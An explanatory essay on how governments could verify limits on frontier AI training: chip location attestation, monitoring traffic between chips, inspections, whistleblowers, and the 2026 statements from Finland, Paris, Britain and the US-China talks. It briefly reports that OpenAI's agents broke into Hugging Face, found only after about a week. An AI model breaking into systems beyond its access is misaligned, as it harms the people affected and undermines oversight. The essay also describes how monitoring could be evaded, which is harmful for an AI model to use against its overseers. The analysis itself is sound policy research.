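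Chips could also report their location. In one method, a trusted server sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem farther away, but not nearer. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Barnett wants new chips to have tamper-resistant location devices and to work only while their location can be verified.

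A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, whereas a finished model can run on a few. A device that measured traffic between chips could therefore help inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Barnett describes the monitoring tools of 2026 as early work that must get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand an attack by a state.

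If rivals didn't trust the tools, each could unplug its chips and let the other's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but it would also stop the useful work that existing models do, so countries would lose much more by joining.

On-site inspectors could check that nobody had tampered with the devices. Barnett also suggests placing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power stations. No international agreement gives anyone the right to inspect an AI company. The nearest equivalent in 2026 was METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but METR needed the companies' permission, and both companies could keep evidence from the public.

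Despite deep distrust, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed under the START nuclear weapons treaties to let each other's inspectors into sensitive sites. The inspectors mainly counted missiles, bombers and warheads. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, so START is a better precedent for inspecting chips, which can be counted, than for inspecting research. Inspections can also lapse. Those under New START, the last of the treaties, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

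Whistleblowers could reveal things that hardware can't, such as a secret project or a false report to a regulator. A California law passed in 2025 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. Governments that signed a declaration in Paris in November 2026 promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. Neither would help someone in a secret military laboratory much. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

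### How governments could lose the power to restrain AI

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty. Barnett starts from that treaty's cap on training and asks whether governments could still impose such a cap if they later decided they needed one.

Governments might be unable to check limits if AI chips spread too widely. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly through legal sales and smuggling. Researchers are also learning to train a single model across many separate sites, and AI companies continue to publish their methods. A developer could use these methods to combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or using their intelligence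 agencies. These measures would be harder or more intrusive than monitoring large data centres, and a skilled adversary might evade them.

Better algorithms would also weaken the cap, as Scher and colleagues warned. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need ten in about six years at the lower rate, or in about 20 months at the higher rate. Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would also need some limits on research.

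Released models would be even harder to deal with. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models are about a terabyte each, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Even a developer that never released its dangerous model couldn't prove it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions.

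Until someone trains a dangerous model, governments need to watch only the clusters that could train one. After that, they have to watch every cluster that could run it. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any that could substantially help develop a more harmful successor. Judging by METR's findings at Anthropic, some existing models may already meet this definition or come close.

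Barnett lists 15 developments that could make restraint harder and judges how easily people could reverse each one. The five that are almost impossible to reverse all concern software or knowledge, such as better algorithms and the release of dangerous models, which can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded them. Four are reversible, and three of those are political, including states' refusal to accept inspections, which leaders can later reconsider.

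This applies the incremental argument to governments' power over AI. Each chip sale, published method or released model makes little difference by itself, and Barnett accepts that nobody knows how many would be too many. That uncertainty is a good reason to adopt precautions that require little effort and that governments could later undo, though it doesn't justify a halt on its own.

Several of Barnett's recommendations fit that description. Governments would locate existing chips, pay for research on monitoring, and require companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips. The United States and China could begin telling each other where their main data centres are and what their models, including unreleased ones, can do. Barnett also makes more burdensome recommendations. He wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would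 rent computing power instead, and to keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

### Rivals, secrecy and power

If careful developers hold back, less careful ones may overtake them. Rendall and colleagues link this worry to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many groups can each take a dangerous step and the least cautious one determines the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working towards artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. If each project independently had a 2% chance of breaking a limit, there would be about a 77% chance that at least one would break it. But most of those groups can't afford to train a frontier model. If only five can, the chance falls to about 10%. Controlling chips would therefore help a great deal, for as long as frontier AI needs large numbers of them.

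Some people conclude that those who are careful should race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for extra alignment work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American government would use its lead this way, or that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without trying to stop it. China could also respond by speeding up, which would shrink the lead the plan depends on.

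Limits might push research into secrecy, where outsiders couldn't learn from its accidents. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI cooperated, and a secret military project probably wouldn't cooperate. Rendall and colleagues point out that racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A secret project would have trouble buying chips and hiring well-known researchers, so it would probably advance more slowly than an open one. But if 260 hidden chips can reach the draft treaty's limit in three months, a secret project might still advance too quickly.

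Enforcement would also concentrate power. If small buyers had to rent their chips, more of the world's compute would belong to a few cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models themselves. A university or start-up could lose the chips it relies on for research because its supplier objected to the work. Chips that stop working when they can't prove their location would be even more sensitive, since whoever controlled the system might be able to shut down another country's data centres.

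Rendall and colleagues warn that winning the race would concentrate power too, because an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take over the United States. A shared inspectorate would be harder for one government to abuse, because rival governments would have their own staff in it. But their rivalry could paralyse the inspectorate, as the Soviet Union and the United States found when they discussed the Baruch Plan.

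If inspectors found a violation, someone would still have to act on it. Barnett thinks governments might have to use military force in extreme cases. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, but think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would also be worried enough to enforce the rules. They could more easily justify action against a hidden data centre than against suspected research.

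Distrust between the United States and China makes limits harder to agree and check. Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing towards superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story that it is racing is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. This evidence comes from what China says and does in public, so it can't rule out a secret programme. But if Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of a race could start one.

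They see more promise in sharing safety research, which doesn't require inspections. No country benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so a government that found a reliable method of alignment would have good reason to share it. It might hesitate if the method also made AI more capable, as some alignment methods do. Sharing safety research wouldn't limit any research, but it could make AI safer while governments argued about limits.

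### What governments have said and signed

Governments made several joint statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, but none limited a line of research. On 21 September the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and called on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". That wording might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, depending on what counts as deployment.

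The signatories also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. They didn't define the thresholds, and they asked members only to explore creating the institution, not to commit to it. Still, a body that could verify companies' tests might later be able to verify limits. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, although other leaders could still endorse the statement.

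In the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron's government announced on 9 November, developers promise to "implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", even during training and internal use (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration also names loss of control as a risk and commits the signatories to common evaluation methods. But it does not specify when a company must shut a model down, and developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incident reports, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

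The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies as signatories of the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft appear on both lists. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration had no means of enforcement.

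Britain hopes to get a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warns that AI able to build itself without human control is bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". The proposed compact has four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they "can tell when it is going wrong and step in"
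- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it

Burnham names recursive self-improvement as the danger, but none of the guardrails explicitly limits it. The first guardrail could imply a limit, because a company that can't show that people could step in would have to stop or slow down. That test would be demanding, since Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish details of new standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Those standards could give inspectors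 something specific to check.

Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI between the US and Chinese governments, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. At a White House summit in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

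They disagreed about going further. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same article, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

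After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would limit how armed forces use AI, but not AI research. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. President Biden and Xi made a similar statement in 2024 about keeping human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it didn't amount to a formal agreement.

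In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. A government that thinks it is years ahead has little reason to accept a limit that would let its rival catch up. China might see a cap on training as a way to make the American lead permanent.

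The Brookings article recommends a dialogue in which each side regularly shares how it identifies and reduces particular risks, without negotiating. This is close to what the two governments have begun, and it is easier to agree on because neither has to give anything up. The incident channel could also prepare them for verification by giving officials practice in telling a rival about their own side's failures. But a government can report only the incidents it knows about, and OpenAI took about a week to find evidence that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even an honest government could therefore be late with a warning.
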